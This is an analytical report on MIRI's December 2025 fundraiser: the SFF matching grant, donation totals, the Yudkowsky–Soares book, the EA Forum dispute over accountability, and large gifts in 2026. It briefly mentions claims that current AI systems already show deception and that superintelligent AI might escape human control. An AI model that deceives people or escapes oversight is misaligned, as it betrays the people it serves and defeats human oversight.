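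The twelve evaluators worked in three groups, called the Main, Fairness and Freedom Tracks. The three people on the Freedom Track accounted for $1,561,000 of MIRI's grant, or 97%. The Main Track contributed $46,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. SFF also simulated an evaluator with the average view of all twelve, whose allocation to MIRI was zero. SFF designs the process to favour organisations that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the grant shows that MIRI had at least one strong supporter but is little guide to what the others thought.

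Bourgon and Soares were two of the six evaluators on the Main Track. Since that track contributed so little, their own scores cannot explain the size of MIRI's grant, although the evaluators discussed applications with each other.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began letting organisations ask for some or all of their money as a matching pledge. It wanted to make grantees less dependent on Tallinn and give other donors a reason to contribute. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants who chose matching also received more weight in the calculation. The software estimated how much good the grant would do together with the outside donations needed to claim it, then divided this by the good the grant would do alone. If a $100,000 pledge brought in another $100,000 and every dollar was equally useful, the result would be two, and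 the software would double the value evaluators had placed on each dollar for that organisation. In practice the figure would usually be lower, because additional money tends to be less useful and some organisations fail to claim their full match.

MIRI chose a matching rate of one dollar for every dollar donated. By default, SFF pays the part of a pledge that an organisation has earned, if it is at least $10,000 in a quarter. If MIRI had raised $800,000, it could have expected another $800,000 from SFF. MIRI told donors that it would get the grant only if they matched it, which could sound as if a partial match would earn nothing.

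MIRI also chose its deadline, 31 December 2025, which was the earliest of four dates SFF offered. The latest was 30 September 2026, and only four of the 29 organisations with matching pledges picked the earliest. An early deadline gives donors a reason to act quickly, and this one fell on the last day of MIRI's campaign. But MIRI had by far the largest pledge, so it was risking the most money on a single month of fundraising after six years without a campaign.

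Donors often suspect that a matching donor would have given the money anyway. In an online discussion of the campaign, someone who worked part-time for SFF said that any unclaimed money would go back to Tallinn. They guessed that if MIRI hadn't asked for matching, SFF would have given it somewhat less, without conditions. If so, donors did control whether MIRI got the $1.6 million, but mainly because MIRI had asked for it as a match.

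### What MIRI offered as results

The appeal relied most heavily on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods and knowledge, everyone on Earth will die. They hoped to persuade enough officials and ordinary readers that governments would prevent this.

Much of what MIRI reported about the book is easy to check. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and the *New Yorker* listed it among the year's best books so far. Newspapers and magazines reviewed it widely, with some reviewers calling it essential and others dismissing it. Its endorsers included Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general. Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon also supported it,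 so it had supporters on both sides of American politics. Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to Ezra Klein, Sam Harris, Hank Green and others, which MIRI said had drawn millions of views.

These results show that the book got the attention MIRI had hoped for when it planned its communications strategy in 2024. They are much weaker evidence that it changed what readers believed or what governments did. MIRI agreed that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence, but pointed out that mainstream reporting on the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of a superintelligent AI escaping human control. The book may have contributed to this, but AI was also advancing quickly in 2025, which gave journalists other reasons to write about its dangers.

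MIRI also told donors that the book, though a bestseller, would not help pay its bills, because producing and promoting it had cost far more than any income it brought in. The authors had warned before publication that they would "never see a dime" unless sales far exceeded their expectations. MIRI regarded the book as a way to raise the alarm, so its success strengthened the case for donating even though the income recovered only a little of the cost.

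MIRI had also published an annotated draft treaty on the book's website when the book came out. Its governance team then expanded this into a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence and wrote additional posts explaining particular points. Anyone could read the draft and look for weaknesses, which outsiders could not do with most of MIRI's research between 2018 and 2020. MIRI did not report that any government had adopted or formally considered the draft.

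Some of the team's contact with officials was also public. In late November, a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited Bourgon to testify. Aaron Scher was invited to speak on a panel for the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board about how to verify what countries do with AI. In 2024 and 2025, the team also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI companies.

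For the influence of all this work, donors had to rely on MIRI's descriptions of private conversations. MIRI said that:

- several members of the US Congress had told it that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking
- its discussions with policymakers felt much more productive than they had a year earlier
- people in government and at think tanks found the governance team's papers useful, and some thought they were among the best of their kind

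MIRI named none of these people, which is understandable, since officials may speak more openly when they expect privacy. But politicians are often polite to visitors, and those who disliked the book had less reason to tell its authors' employer. MIRI's staff may also have remembered the encouraging meetings more readily than the discouraging ones. The reports are probably accurate about what people said, and some members of Congress may well have changed their minds. Donors could not tell how many had, or whether any would support a halt. MIRI wrote that it "remains to be seen" how much these conversations would lead to action.

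### A slow start and a late rush

With about a week left, the campaign seemed to be failing. A prospective donor posted online that the total was only $547,024, including matching. Donors had given about $273,000 of that. At that rate, donations would reach about $368,000 by the end of the year, and MIRI would lose more than $1.2 million of the matching grant. The donor called this "borderline catastrophic", gave about $1,000 and promoted the campaign on social media.

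Others in the discussion wondered why MIRI was not doing more to advertise the fundraiser. One person guessed that MIRI might have other funders ready to step in, but had no evidence for this. The part-time SFF worker warned that a poor result could also make SFF less enthusiastic about funding MIRI in later years.

The prospective donor had expected giving to pick up at the end of the year, and it did. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $514,853 in direct gifts before 25 December and $1,287,584 from that day on. Donors gave about $21,000 a day on average in the first 24 days and $184,000 a day in the last seven. They gave $582,427 on 31 December alone, nearly a third of the total.

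The campaign had also been doing better than its public total suggested. By MIRI's final count, donors had given nearly twice as much before 25 December as that total showed around the 23rd. Some of the difference may have arrived on Christmas Eve. The rest was probably money MIRI had not yet recorded, such as cheques in the post.

MIRI credited donors who rallied at the end to secure the full match. The figures fit this explanation. When 31 December began, direct gifts stood at $1,220,010, about $387,000 short of what MIRI needed, and the last day's gifts more than closed the gap. But many Americans donate in the last days of December anyway, so that they can deduct the gifts from that year's income. MIRI's largest gift in the 2017 campaign had also come near the end of the month. In 2025 the match deadline and the end of the tax year fell on the same day, so it is impossible to say how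 much of the rush each caused.

Direct gifts eventually exceeded the SFF grant by about $195,000. Assuming all the gifts qualified, no single donation smaller than that changed how much SFF had to pay. Donors could not have known this in December, when each dollar they gave seemed likely to bring another from Tallinn.

MIRI's margin may also have been smaller than $195,000. In January it had counted just over $1.6 million in direct gifts, the figure it first announced on its website. It later added cheques that donors had mailed before the deadline, employers' matching payments, pledges and grants from donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which people recommend gifts). Much of this money reached MIRI in early 2026. Under the default rules of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), only gifts that an organisation receives by its deadline count, so some of the late money may not have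 qualified. But donations that arrived in the autumn, after SFF had announced its pledges and before the campaign began, could count towards the match. MIRI said it secured the full amount.

### Why MIRI published two totals

MIRI raised $1,802,437 in direct gifts, but it gave two different totals including the match. One was $3,402,437 and the other was $3,409,437.

The $7,000 difference comes from rounding. MIRI described the SFF grant as $1.6 million throughout the campaign, and adding that to the direct gifts gives the lower total. The exact grant was $1,607,000, which gives the higher total. The higher total is correct if SFF paid the grant in full.

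Part of the grant may not have been a match. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists MIRI's $1,607,000 as a matching pledge of $1,392,000 and a "speculation grant" of $215,000, which is an award SFF makes before its evaluators have finished, usually to organisations that need money quickly. If MIRI already had the $215,000, donors needed to give only $1,392,000 to claim the rest, and calling the whole $1.6 million a match overstated the effect of their gifts by about 15%.

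More likely, the smaller amount was conditional too. SFF reported $880,000 in speculation grants across all organisations that it would pay only if the recipients raised matching funds. MIRI's $215,000 could have been part of that total, which would fit what MIRI told donors. Either way, MIRI raised enough to claim the full amount.

Including the match, MIRI raised 57% of its $6 million goal. It received all the matching money on offer, so the shortfall of about $2.6 million was entirely in direct gifts, which came to 41% of the $4.4 million it had hoped for. The $3.4 million raised, added to the $10 million it expected to have, meant MIRI would start 2026 with enough money for about 1.7 years. Two donors soon made up the shortfall with much larger gifts.

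### Whether it was a record

MIRI called the campaign its largest ever, which is true when matching funds are included. That total was about $900,000 more than the $2,504,625 MIRI reported for 2017.

That earlier total also included $300,000 in matching money from the poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley (MIRI, 2017). Without their match, the 2017 campaign raised $2,204,625, about $402,000 more than donors gave in 2025. The record therefore depends on SFF's much larger match.

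The table compares the three campaigns. For 2019, it subtracts only Facebook's match. Employers' matching gifts count as direct gifts in all three years.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total with matching | $2,504,625 | $601,120 | $3,409,437 |
| Outside matching | $300,000 | $45,915 | $1,607,000 |
| Direct gifts | $2,204,625 | $555,205 | $1,802,437 |
| Donors | 358 | 259 | about 350 |
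| Average direct gift | $6,158 | $2,144 | $5,150 |

After adjusting for inflation, the record 2025 total was only slightly higher than the 2017 total. US consumer prices rose by a little over 30% between the two campaigns, so the 2017 total was worth about $3.3 million in 2025 dollars. MIRI was also spending much more by 2025. The 2017 campaign raised more than MIRI spent that year, while the 2025 total would cover about five months of its 2026 budget.

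But the 2017 result depended heavily on one donor and on high cryptocurrency prices. Vitalik Buterin gave $763,970, more than a third of the direct gifts. Without his gift, they would have been smaller than in 2025. MIRI also received $367,575 from Christian Calderon, a Bitcoin investor, and $100,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Cryptocurrency accounted for 66% of the 2017 total, including the poker players' match, and the remaining $850,000 or so came in conventional currency.

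In 2025, by contrast, cryptocurrency prices fell for much of the last three months of the year. MIRI suggested that this may have reduced donations from people who had made money from cryptocurrency. It did not publish how much it received in cryptocurrency, so the size of any effect is unknown. Another gift of $403,000, which a single donor like Buterin could have made, would have taken direct giving past the 2017 level.

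The number of large donors hardly changed between 2017 and 2025. In 2017, 42 donors gave between $5,000 and $50,000, and at least four gave more. In 2025, about 50 gave around $5,000 or more. The total number of donors was also roughly the same, despite a bestselling book and a huge increase in public interest in AI since 2017, when few people outside the field had heard of MIRI. MIRI reported 358 donors for 2017 on its website but 341 in a newsletter.

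### New and returning donors

Direct gifts to the campaign totaled more than three times as much as in 2019. There were about 35% more donors, and the average gift was 2.4 times as large.

The number of donors may have grown by less than 35%, because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person and had unusually many of them in 2019. A few large gifts would also raise the average even if most people gave no more than before. MIRI has not published the size of its largest gifts in 2025 or what the typical donor gave.

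A year earlier, MIRI had asked whether people who had funded its alignment research would also support its new strategy of communications and policy work. At least some did. Of the roughly 350 donors to the campaign, 155 had given before, and they supplied 62% of the money given directly. Their share was about $1.1 million, twice what all donors gave directly in 2019.

The other 195 donors were new. They gave 38% of the money, or about $685,000, more than the whole 2019 campaign raised. Their gifts averaged about $3,500, compared with $7,200 for returning donors. MIRI did not say how many came through the book, but the book and its publicity are an obvious explanation for at least some of them.

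It's harder to tell how many earlier supporters MIRI had lost. Even if all 155 returning donors had given in 2019, about 100 of that year's 259 donors did not take part in 2025. Some may have disagreed with the new strategy. Others had probably moved on to other causes or lost touch with MIRI after six years without a campaign.

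## The argument over what MIRI should show its donors

MIRI also posted its December 2025 appeal on the EA Forum, where commenters argued over how much MIRI should explain before asking the public for millions of dollars, and whether its leaders' judgement on AI deserved support at all.

### The request for a record

One commenter asked for a concrete list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the past several years. They believed that MIRI had kept most of its work private for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. They wrote that this might be reasonable when asking a large private donor for money, but was a poor way to raise a large sum from the public. They said MIRI could still tell donors roughly what kind of work it was doing on a project it thought too dangerous to describe, how many hours staff had spent on it and what the results were.

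Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own views, replied in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. He said MIRI published no complete list of outputs and costs because it wanted to stay free to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of working, without fully justifying every one. He also wanted MIRI to avoid attempting only work whose benefits are easy to trace. MIRI had kept research private by default for years, but he thought the commenter had made too much of secrecy, which he said was not the reason for the missing list.

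Sabien divided donors into two kinds. Some will fund a series of experiments that mostly fail, in the hope of an occasional great success. Others want to buy "a specific known product". He said this second group should give less to MIRI, which had never been that predictable and did not intend to become so.

Sabien's answer was unusually frank for a charity in the middle of a fundraiser, but it was hard to reconcile with the size of the campaign. Sabien accepted that most EA Forum readers wanted measurable results, and said MIRI posted there mainly for the few who didn't, and because the two communities shared a history. But MIRI was asking for $4.4 million. If it wanted money only from people willing to back long shots on trust, it needed either many such donors or a few very rich ones, and it later wrote that it had been highly uncertain how much support to expect.

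Sabien also copied the exchange to LessWrong, where he said that earlier drafts of the appeal had touched on the subject. MIRI had evidently anticipated the question, but it gave donors an answer only because someone asked.

### What Sabien counted as success

The commenter was not satisfied. They asked which projects had been great successes, and how MIRI could tell that a project had met its goals and that those goals were worth meeting. They also asked which failures had been reasonable risks, what the past work showed about the team's competence, how MIRI had divided its budget, and whether any past project was similar enough to a planned one to help predict whether it would succeed.

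The commenter did not accept that flexibility excused MIRI from answering. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also changes what it works on. The Clean Air Task Force, a climate group, has run many different political campaigns. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, has almost no peers. The commenter wrote that all three have to put some effort into answering such questions before donors who care about effectiveness will fund them.

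The Clean Air Task Force is the most useful comparison because it also tries to change policy, but it can show results more easily. Governments regularly pass climate laws, and researchers can estimate how much each one cuts emissions. MIRI wants an international agreement with no close precedent, so it has fewer partial successes to count.

Sabien replied by citing two successes and one failure. The first success was the Agent Foundations team, which did MIRI's older mathematical research and, he said, produced many ideas that people now rely on when they discuss agency in AI. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been much less impressed in 2016, although one expert praised the team's work on logical induction in 2017. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, noted in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that MIRI has since dissolved the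 team.

Sabien also called the book a "slam dunk". MIRI (2025) was more cautious in the appeal itself, writing that its goal was an adequate response to the danger rather than media coverage, and that by that test nobody could yet call the book a success. Mowshowitz considered it at least a modest success on its own terms.

The failure was a research push that Sabien dated to 2020 and 2021. He thought it had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. He may be right, but donors can judge that only if they know how likely MIRI thought it was to succeed, what MIRI spent and how it decided to stop. If Sabien meant the programme that MIRI gave up in December 2020, it had spent most of the money before then. MIRI spent $13.8 million in 2019 and 2020, and outsiders do not know how much of that went to the programme.

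Two successes out of three would be remarkable for an organisation whose projects each have a small chance of working. MIRI may have been lucky, or these projects may have been safer than Sabien's description suggests. More likely, he named the projects that came to mind most easily and judged them by whether they produced good work rather than whether they reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

### How much a list of results could tell donors

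Sabien offered some general lessons, apologising that they might not be much use. Projects at MIRI needed someone in charge with a clear and ambitious vision. Small, well-defined projects worked out more often than large, vague ones. Staff estimates of a project's chance of success seemed about right.

MIRI and its donors could check the last claim if MIRI wrote down its estimates before projects began and published them with the results. But long shots are hard to score. If MIRI ran ten projects, each with a 10% chance of success, it would have a 65% chance of at least one success. A much weaker group, whose ten projects each had a 2% chance, would still have an 18% chance of at least one. A single success would therefore be decent evidence, but far from proof, that donors had found the better group, and the better group would have no successes about a third of the time.

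This supports part of Sabien's case, because a count of successes is a poor measure of a group that takes big risks. It is also a reason to publish more about each project. Even when nothing has succeeded, donors can learn something about the staff's judgement from why a project failed, how much it cost and how quickly the staff noticed.

Sabien doubted that MIRI's past work could help donors much, since MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before. He suggested that donors treat the book as evidence that MIRI could change direction and do well at something new, but one example is weak evidence of that. And if past projects are a poor guide to future ones, MIRI's successes as well as its failures should count for less in deciding whether to give.

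### The case for giving without detailed accounts

Writing a better record would not cost much. MIRI planned to spend about $5.4 million on staff in 2026. If that pays for around 30 people, a month of one employee's time costs about $15,000, or 0.3% of the staff budget. The more serious concern is that having to justify projects would change which ones MIRI chose.

Writing about charities in general, Mowshowitz argues that people who must keep applying for money get distracted from their work and start choosing projects that will look good to whoever judges them next. He believes this has done great damage to academic science. He would rather donors reward people for what they have already achieved and trust them to choose their next project, instead of making them "constantly reprove their cost effectiveness" every year.

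He also warns against asking only what one more dollar would do. If a charity with one excellent project and one mediocre one funds the excellent project first, a donor who thinks this way sees only the mediocre project left to fund and gives elsewhere. This gives the charity an incentive to leave its best work at risk, because it would raise more money that way.

Anonymous donors pay Mowshowitz to write full time with almost no conditions. He therefore knows the advantages of this kind of support at first hand, but also has a reason to favour it.

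His argument still depends on trust that a group has earned. A donor who has followed MIRI for twenty years may know enough to give on that basis, but most of the 195 new donors in 2025 did not. Mowshowitz says he relies heavily on track records when judging policy groups, because it is otherwise so hard to tell which ones are effective.

Much of the EA Forum commenter's request was for an account of finished work. Sabien mainly defended MIRI's freedom to start projects without justifying them first. MIRI could keep that freedom and still explain afterwards what it had tried. Staff might choose slightly safer projects if they knew MIRI would later give such an account. This effect should be small if readers expect most long shots to fail, and Sabien said MIRI wanted donors who expect that.

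MIRI also seems willing to explain itself to some people. Sabien described its budget as covering a core administration that always needs money, a pool of funds that it can use fairly freely, and money that allies might give for a particular project if MIRI made a good case. Those allies presumably hear more about the project than the public does. In the 2026 budget it showed ordinary donors, MIRI assumed some "large projects" without naming them.

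### Doubts about MIRI's leaders

Yarrow Bouchard, who once helped run a university effective altruism group, raised a different objection. She quoted Clara Collier, who had reviewed the book for *Asterisk* and thought its authors could not revise their beliefs. When Yudkowsky first wrote about the dangers of AI, he imagined systems that people would program by hand. Modern systems are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, much of it human writing. Collier argued that this might make them less dangerous, because human writing contains human values, yet MIRI's conclusions had not changed.

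Sabien answered that MIRI's argument depended on how powerful the AI was and whether anyone could determine what it aimed for, and had never depended on how people built it. He thought deep learning had made things worse, because people grow neural networks without understanding how they work. He compared the situation to playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. He added that the book's online supplement answered the point about human writing at length.

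The comparison explains how someone could be right about the outcome despite getting the details wrong. But a chess program is designed to be an opponent, and the dispute is about whether a superintelligent AI would oppose people.

A third commenter pressed this point. They thought it reasonable to say that powerful AI would be hard to make safe, but the book makes the much stronger claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone. The commenter argued that MIRI needed arguments about how real AI systems work to rule out other outcomes. For example, an AI might defeat humanity and then strike a deal with it, or it might have no goals of its own and simply do what people told it to. Sabien endorsed both claims and saw no conflict between them. He warned against relying on what one can imagine, and said that current systems already showed deception and other faults that MIRI had predicted.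 Those faults are good evidence that alignment is hard, but weaker evidence that failure would kill everyone.

### A disputed memory

Bouchard had also written that, as late as 2015 or 2016, Yudkowsky thought symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to produce human-level intelligence. In symbolic AI, programmers write down rules and concepts for a machine to reason with. She said he had never explained why he changed his mind.

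Another commenter replied that Bouchard appeared to have made this up, and quoted a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky said that traditional symbolic systems would never produce general intelligence, even on a computer the size of the moon. Bouchard answered that she was remembering a discussion on Facebook. On 18 January 2026, after finding the Facebook comments, she added a note to her posts saying that she had misremembered some important details and that readers should treat her recollections as unreliable.

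Her correction leaves little support for the claim that Yudkowsky had favoured symbolic AI. But the same 2008 post shows that he was sceptical of neural networks. Sabien agreed that some of Yudkowsky's guesses about methods had been wrong, and Collier gave Yudkowsky credit for admitting this mistake.

In November 2026, Bouchard was still arguing that Yudkowsky abandons major beliefs without explanation. Her other example was his early view that nanotechnology had at least a 70% chance of wiping out humanity by 2015. Her criticism is almost the opposite of Collier's complaint that he cannot change his mind. Both can be true only if his reasons change while his conclusion, that humanity is in great danger, stays the same.

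By 2017, MIRI had responded to the rise of deep learning in a way that fits Sabien's account. Its 2017 research programme looked for an alternative to gradient descent because people could not understand the systems gradient descent produced. But MIRI kept most of that research private, which may be one reason critics could not see how its thinking had developed.

Arguments from old predictions are also difficult to settle. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an earlier EA Forum post, collected examples of what looked like poor forecasting by Yudkowsky. After readers objected, its writer accepted that one example could be read more favourably and needed either more caveats or removal. In another discussion, a commenter argued that the success of simple neural networks had supported Yudkowsky's views more than those of his old debating opponent, the economist Robin Hanson.

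### Whether MIRI's leaders suit public advocacy

Bouchard doubted that Yudkowsky, despite his salary of about $600,000, understood deep learning well enough to make technical arguments about it. Sabien replied that experts disagreed about this, and that many respected researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, thought Yudkowsky worth listening to. Bouchard pointed out that Hinton shared Yudkowsky's general concern about extinction but had not, as far as she knew, vouched for his technical knowledge. She was right that these are different, but a donor can accept the case for a halt on Hinton's authority without relying on Yudkowsky's.

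She also alleged that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI reacted to criticism with rage and tried to humiliate their critics. She thought an inability to hear criticism made people much worse at research and would be an even more serious problem now that MIRI's job was persuasion. Sabien said her description seemed false. Another reader thanked him and rated his explanations at least as highly as those of MIRI's senior staff in recent years.

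Comment threads are a poor test of this objection because they attract people who already have strong feelings about MIRI. MIRI's work with officials and journalists is more relevant. The book won endorsements from both left and right, and a Canadian parliamentary committee invited Bourgon to testify, so MIRI's manner did not put those people off. It may have put off others whom outsiders never hear about.

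Readers' votes are not much help either. Downvotes on Bouchard's comments about MIRI triggered an EA Forum rule that limited her to one comment a day. Some users thought the limit was unfair to someone with unpopular opinions. Another thought that people often downvoted her comments because they found the reasoning poor, not merely because they disagreed.

### Outside recommendations

Some donors and reviewers published their reasons for supporting MIRI or work like it. Mowshowitz, whose guide drew on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 and 2025 rounds, gave MIRI his highest confidence rating, which meant he knew enough to be sure it was at least a good choice. He thought MIRI could make good use of more than $2 million and strongly believed it should have the money to pursue whatever approach it thought best, even where he disagreed. But he told readers to donate "if and only if" this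 fitted their own view of the world.

He warned that he had not had time to investigate every group seriously. He also left out groups he considered poor choices, so readers cannot see which ones he judged worse than MIRI. His first choice overall was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

Michael Dickens, who publishes his reasoning about where to give each year, chose a problem before choosing organisations. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he ranked misaligned AI as the greatest threat to humanity's survival and considered policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research. He hoped his donations would increase the chance of a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, and he liked MIRI's book. These views favour MIRI's change of strategy, but they do not show whether MIRI would use a donation better than another group that wants the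 same ban.

### Which disagreements better records would settle

Records would be most useful to donors like Dickens, who already want a halt and have to choose between organisations. These donors could compare what each group spent and what followed. MIRI told donors that its book had cost far more than it earned but gave neither figure, so outsiders could not compare the book with a cheaper campaign. MIRI could also publish how many officials its staff had met and how many asked for a second meeting, without naming anyone. It already hoped to hire someone to measure which arguments work, and sharing that person's findings would meet part of the commenter's request.

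Other donors disagree with MIRI about the danger itself. Suppose two people agree that a gift would make a halt slightly more likely, but one puts the chance of catastrophe without a halt at 90% and the other at 1%. Ignoring the downsides of a halt, the gift is worth 90 times as much to the first person as to the second. Better records could rarely close so large a gap. In the earlier example of ten long shots, seeing at least one success would shift the odds in favour of the better group by a factor of less than four.

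Good records might even have the reverse effect on people who think a halt would do harm, because proof that MIRI was good at influencing governments would give them more reason to oppose it. Bouchard noted that Yudkowsky himself had indicated that his preferred policy might increase the risk of war. She also regards large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, as a dead end. The rapid progress of 2026 counts heavily against that view, but anyone who held it would see little danger for a halt to prevent.

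Whether a halt is achievable falls somewhere in between. Bourgon had written in 2024 that policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, so several years without a treaty would match MIRI's expectations and would be little evidence of how well MIRI had done its work. Donors could learn more if MIRI named smaller results in advance, such as a government funding research into how to monitor AI chips, and said how likely it thought each one was by a given date.

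## Early 2026: $12.9 million from two donors

On 8 June 2026, MIRI announced that two donors had given it $12.9 million since the December fundraiser. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy with Cari Tuna, gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as the fundraiser's roughly 350 donors had given directly.

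MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money because the campaign had fallen well short of its $6 million goal. In January, the anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million "to complete our fundraiser goal". Moskovitz's gift came shortly afterwards. MIRI mentioned no limit on when it could spend either gift.

### How much money MIRI had

The table adds each source of money to the $10 million that MIRI had expected to hold at the end of 2025. The last two columns give the runway at $8 million a year, MIRI's median budget for 2026, and at $10 million a year, near the top of its projections.

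| | Reserves (millions) | Years at $8 million | Years at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without a fundraiser | $10.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| After direct gifts | $11.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| After the matching grant | $13.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| After the anonymous gift | $16.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| After the Moskovitz gift | $26.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The anonymous gift was enough to bring MIRI to its two-year target at $8 million a year. Moskovitz's gift paid for another 15 months.

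MIRI said that the fundraiser and the two gifts had "roughly tripled" its reserves. On these figures, they grew to 2.6 times their starting level, so MIRI may have rounded up. It may also have started with less than $10 million, since it spent about $560,000 more in 2025 than it had told donors to expect. For its reserves to triple exactly, it would have needed to start with about $8.2 million and end with about $24.5 million, still enough for three years at $8 million a year. MIRI held $14.97 million at the end of 2024 and spent $7.66 million in 2025, so it could have started with that amount if it took in only $0.8 million before the campaign.

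MIRI said the money would make it much more confident about hiring and carrying out ambitious plans, but it did not publish a new budget with the announcement. With $26.3 million, it could have spent about $13 million a year, 70% more than it spent in 2025, and still met its two-year target at the start of 2026.

### Whether the campaign drew the anonymous gift

The size of the anonymous gift fits MIRI's account of it. In January, MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million in direct gifts, or about $3.2 million with the matching grant, which left a gap of slightly less than $2.8 million. The offer exceeded that gap by about $100,000. MIRI later counted about $200,000 more in direct gifts, which brought the total for the campaign and the anonymous gift to $6.3 million.

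This is good evidence that the campaign at least determined the amount. Without a public goal, the donor would have had no gap to fill. A year earlier, MIRI had asked for support without setting a goal or a closing date, and had received little by the end of December, but it had no book to show people then. The donor has not explained the gift publicly, and may already have wanted to support MIRI and used the goal only to decide how much to give.

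The offer makes it harder to say what the smaller gifts achieved. If the anonymous donor was willing to fill any gap, another $100,000 from the public by January would have reduced the offer by $100,000 and left MIRI with the same total. The public's gifts would then have saved the donor money rather than adding to MIRI's reserves.

However, there was probably a limit to how large a gap the donor would fill. By MIRI's final count, the campaign had raised about $1.03 million before 25 December, including matching money. Had it ended there, the gap would have been about $5 million. Someone prepared to give $2.9 million might not have given $5 million, and might have concluded from the poor result that few people supported MIRI's new strategy. The rush of gifts in the last week may therefore have been worth more than the money it brought in, because it reduced the gap to an amount that one person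 was willing to give.

Gifts that MIRI counted after January did add to its reserves, since the anonymous donor still gave the full $2.9 million.

### Who the anonymous donor might be

MIRI's list of its largest contributors includes "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2026", separate from the two other anonymous Ethereum investors on the list, one of whom gave $15.6 million in 2021. Neither MIRI nor anyone else has publicly identified the new investor as the $2.9 million donor.

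The donor of the $2.9 million and the new investor on MIRI's donor list are probably the same person. MIRI appears to rank the list roughly by amount, and it places the investor between Vitalik Buterin, who has given $5.4 million, and Jaan Tallinn, who has given $1.6 million in his own name. A gift of $2.9 million would fit there. Otherwise, MIRI would have received another gift of more than $1.6 million in early 2026 and left it out of an announcement about major donations.

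The ranking is weaker evidence if MIRI credits Tallinn with the $3.37 million in grants he funds through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the list omits. His total would then be $5 million, and a $2.9 million donor could not rank above him.

If the donor was an Ethereum investor, cryptocurrency wealth mattered more to this round of fundraising than the December results suggested. Falling cryptocurrency prices may have hurt the campaign, but weeks later this one investor would have given MIRI more than all the campaign's direct donors combined.

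### Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy

MIRI gave no reason for Moskovitz's gift, and he does not appear to have published one. The gift came soon after the campaign, within months of the book's publication, and during a period of rapid progress in AI, any of which could have prompted it. The amount equals the campaign's stretch goal, but $10 million is also a round number, so the match may be a coincidence.

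The gift was larger than any grant MIRI had received from Open Philanthropy, including the $7.7 million grant in 2020. Open Philanthropy had published its reasons for its earlier grants, but MIRI credited the new gift to Moskovitz personally, and no similar explanation came with it. Other donors therefore cannot tell whether anyone at Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, assessed MIRI's policy and communications work before he gave.

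Open Philanthropy had given MIRI little since 2020. Its general support grants between 2016 and 2020 came to $14,606,250. By 30 April 2026, MIRI listed Open Philanthropy's total giving as $15,925,143, which leaves about $1.3 million in other funding. MIRI did not say when it received this money, and some may have gone to projects it housed, such as AI Impacts. Even if all of it came after 2020 and paid for MIRI's own work, it would have covered only about two months of spending at the 2025 rate.

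The total also shows that MIRI did not count the $10 million as an Open Philanthropy grant. Moskovitz was not on the April list, perhaps because MIRI had not yet announced his gift.

Adding the gift to Open Philanthropy's total gives $25.9 million, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna. That is well above the roughly $16.6 million from the donor who gave MKR in 2021, so the couple are almost certainly the largest source of money in MIRI's history. Their support had paid for much of MIRI's alignment research, then nearly stopped after MIRI gave up its main programme. In 2024, MIRI had worried that the people who funded its research would not pay for a campaign to halt AI development. Moskovitz did give money after the change, though his reasons may have had little to do with the new strategy.

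The public campaign is much harder to credit with this gift than with the anonymous one. But even a small influence on Moskovitz would have justified the effort. A 10% chance that he gave because of the campaign would be worth $1 million on average, more than half of what the campaign's donors gave directly.

Those donors added less to MIRI's financial security than they could have expected in December. If both large gifts had arrived anyway, MIRI would have had $22.9 million without the campaign, enough for 2.9 years at $8 million a year. The direct gifts and the match together added about five months.

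### Five months before the announcement

In January, a donor offered MIRI enough money to close its funding gap, but MIRI did not tell the public until June. In March, its donate page still had a banner saying the 2025 fundraiser was live, and people who gave that month to help close the gap did not know about the offer.

MIRI may have been waiting for the money to arrive, for Moskovitz to agree to be named, or for its staff to finish counting the December gifts. The banner was probably an oversight. But people who gave in those months had good reason to want the information, because a charity with more than three years of spending in reserve needs the next donation much less than one with 1.7 years.

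### What MIRI has done with the money

MIRI had planned to grow before either gift arrived. In a recruitment notice for its communications team, it called 2026 a year of "ambitious experimentation" and acknowledged that it had neglected some work while launching the book. The governance team was also recruiting, according to MIRI's *Careers*, and had planned an eight-week research fellowship for early 2026. MIRI's *Announcing: 2026 MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* offered fellows $1,200 a week, or $9,600 each, so even ten fellows would have cost less than $100,000 in stipends. MIRI has not reported how many people it has hired since the gifts.

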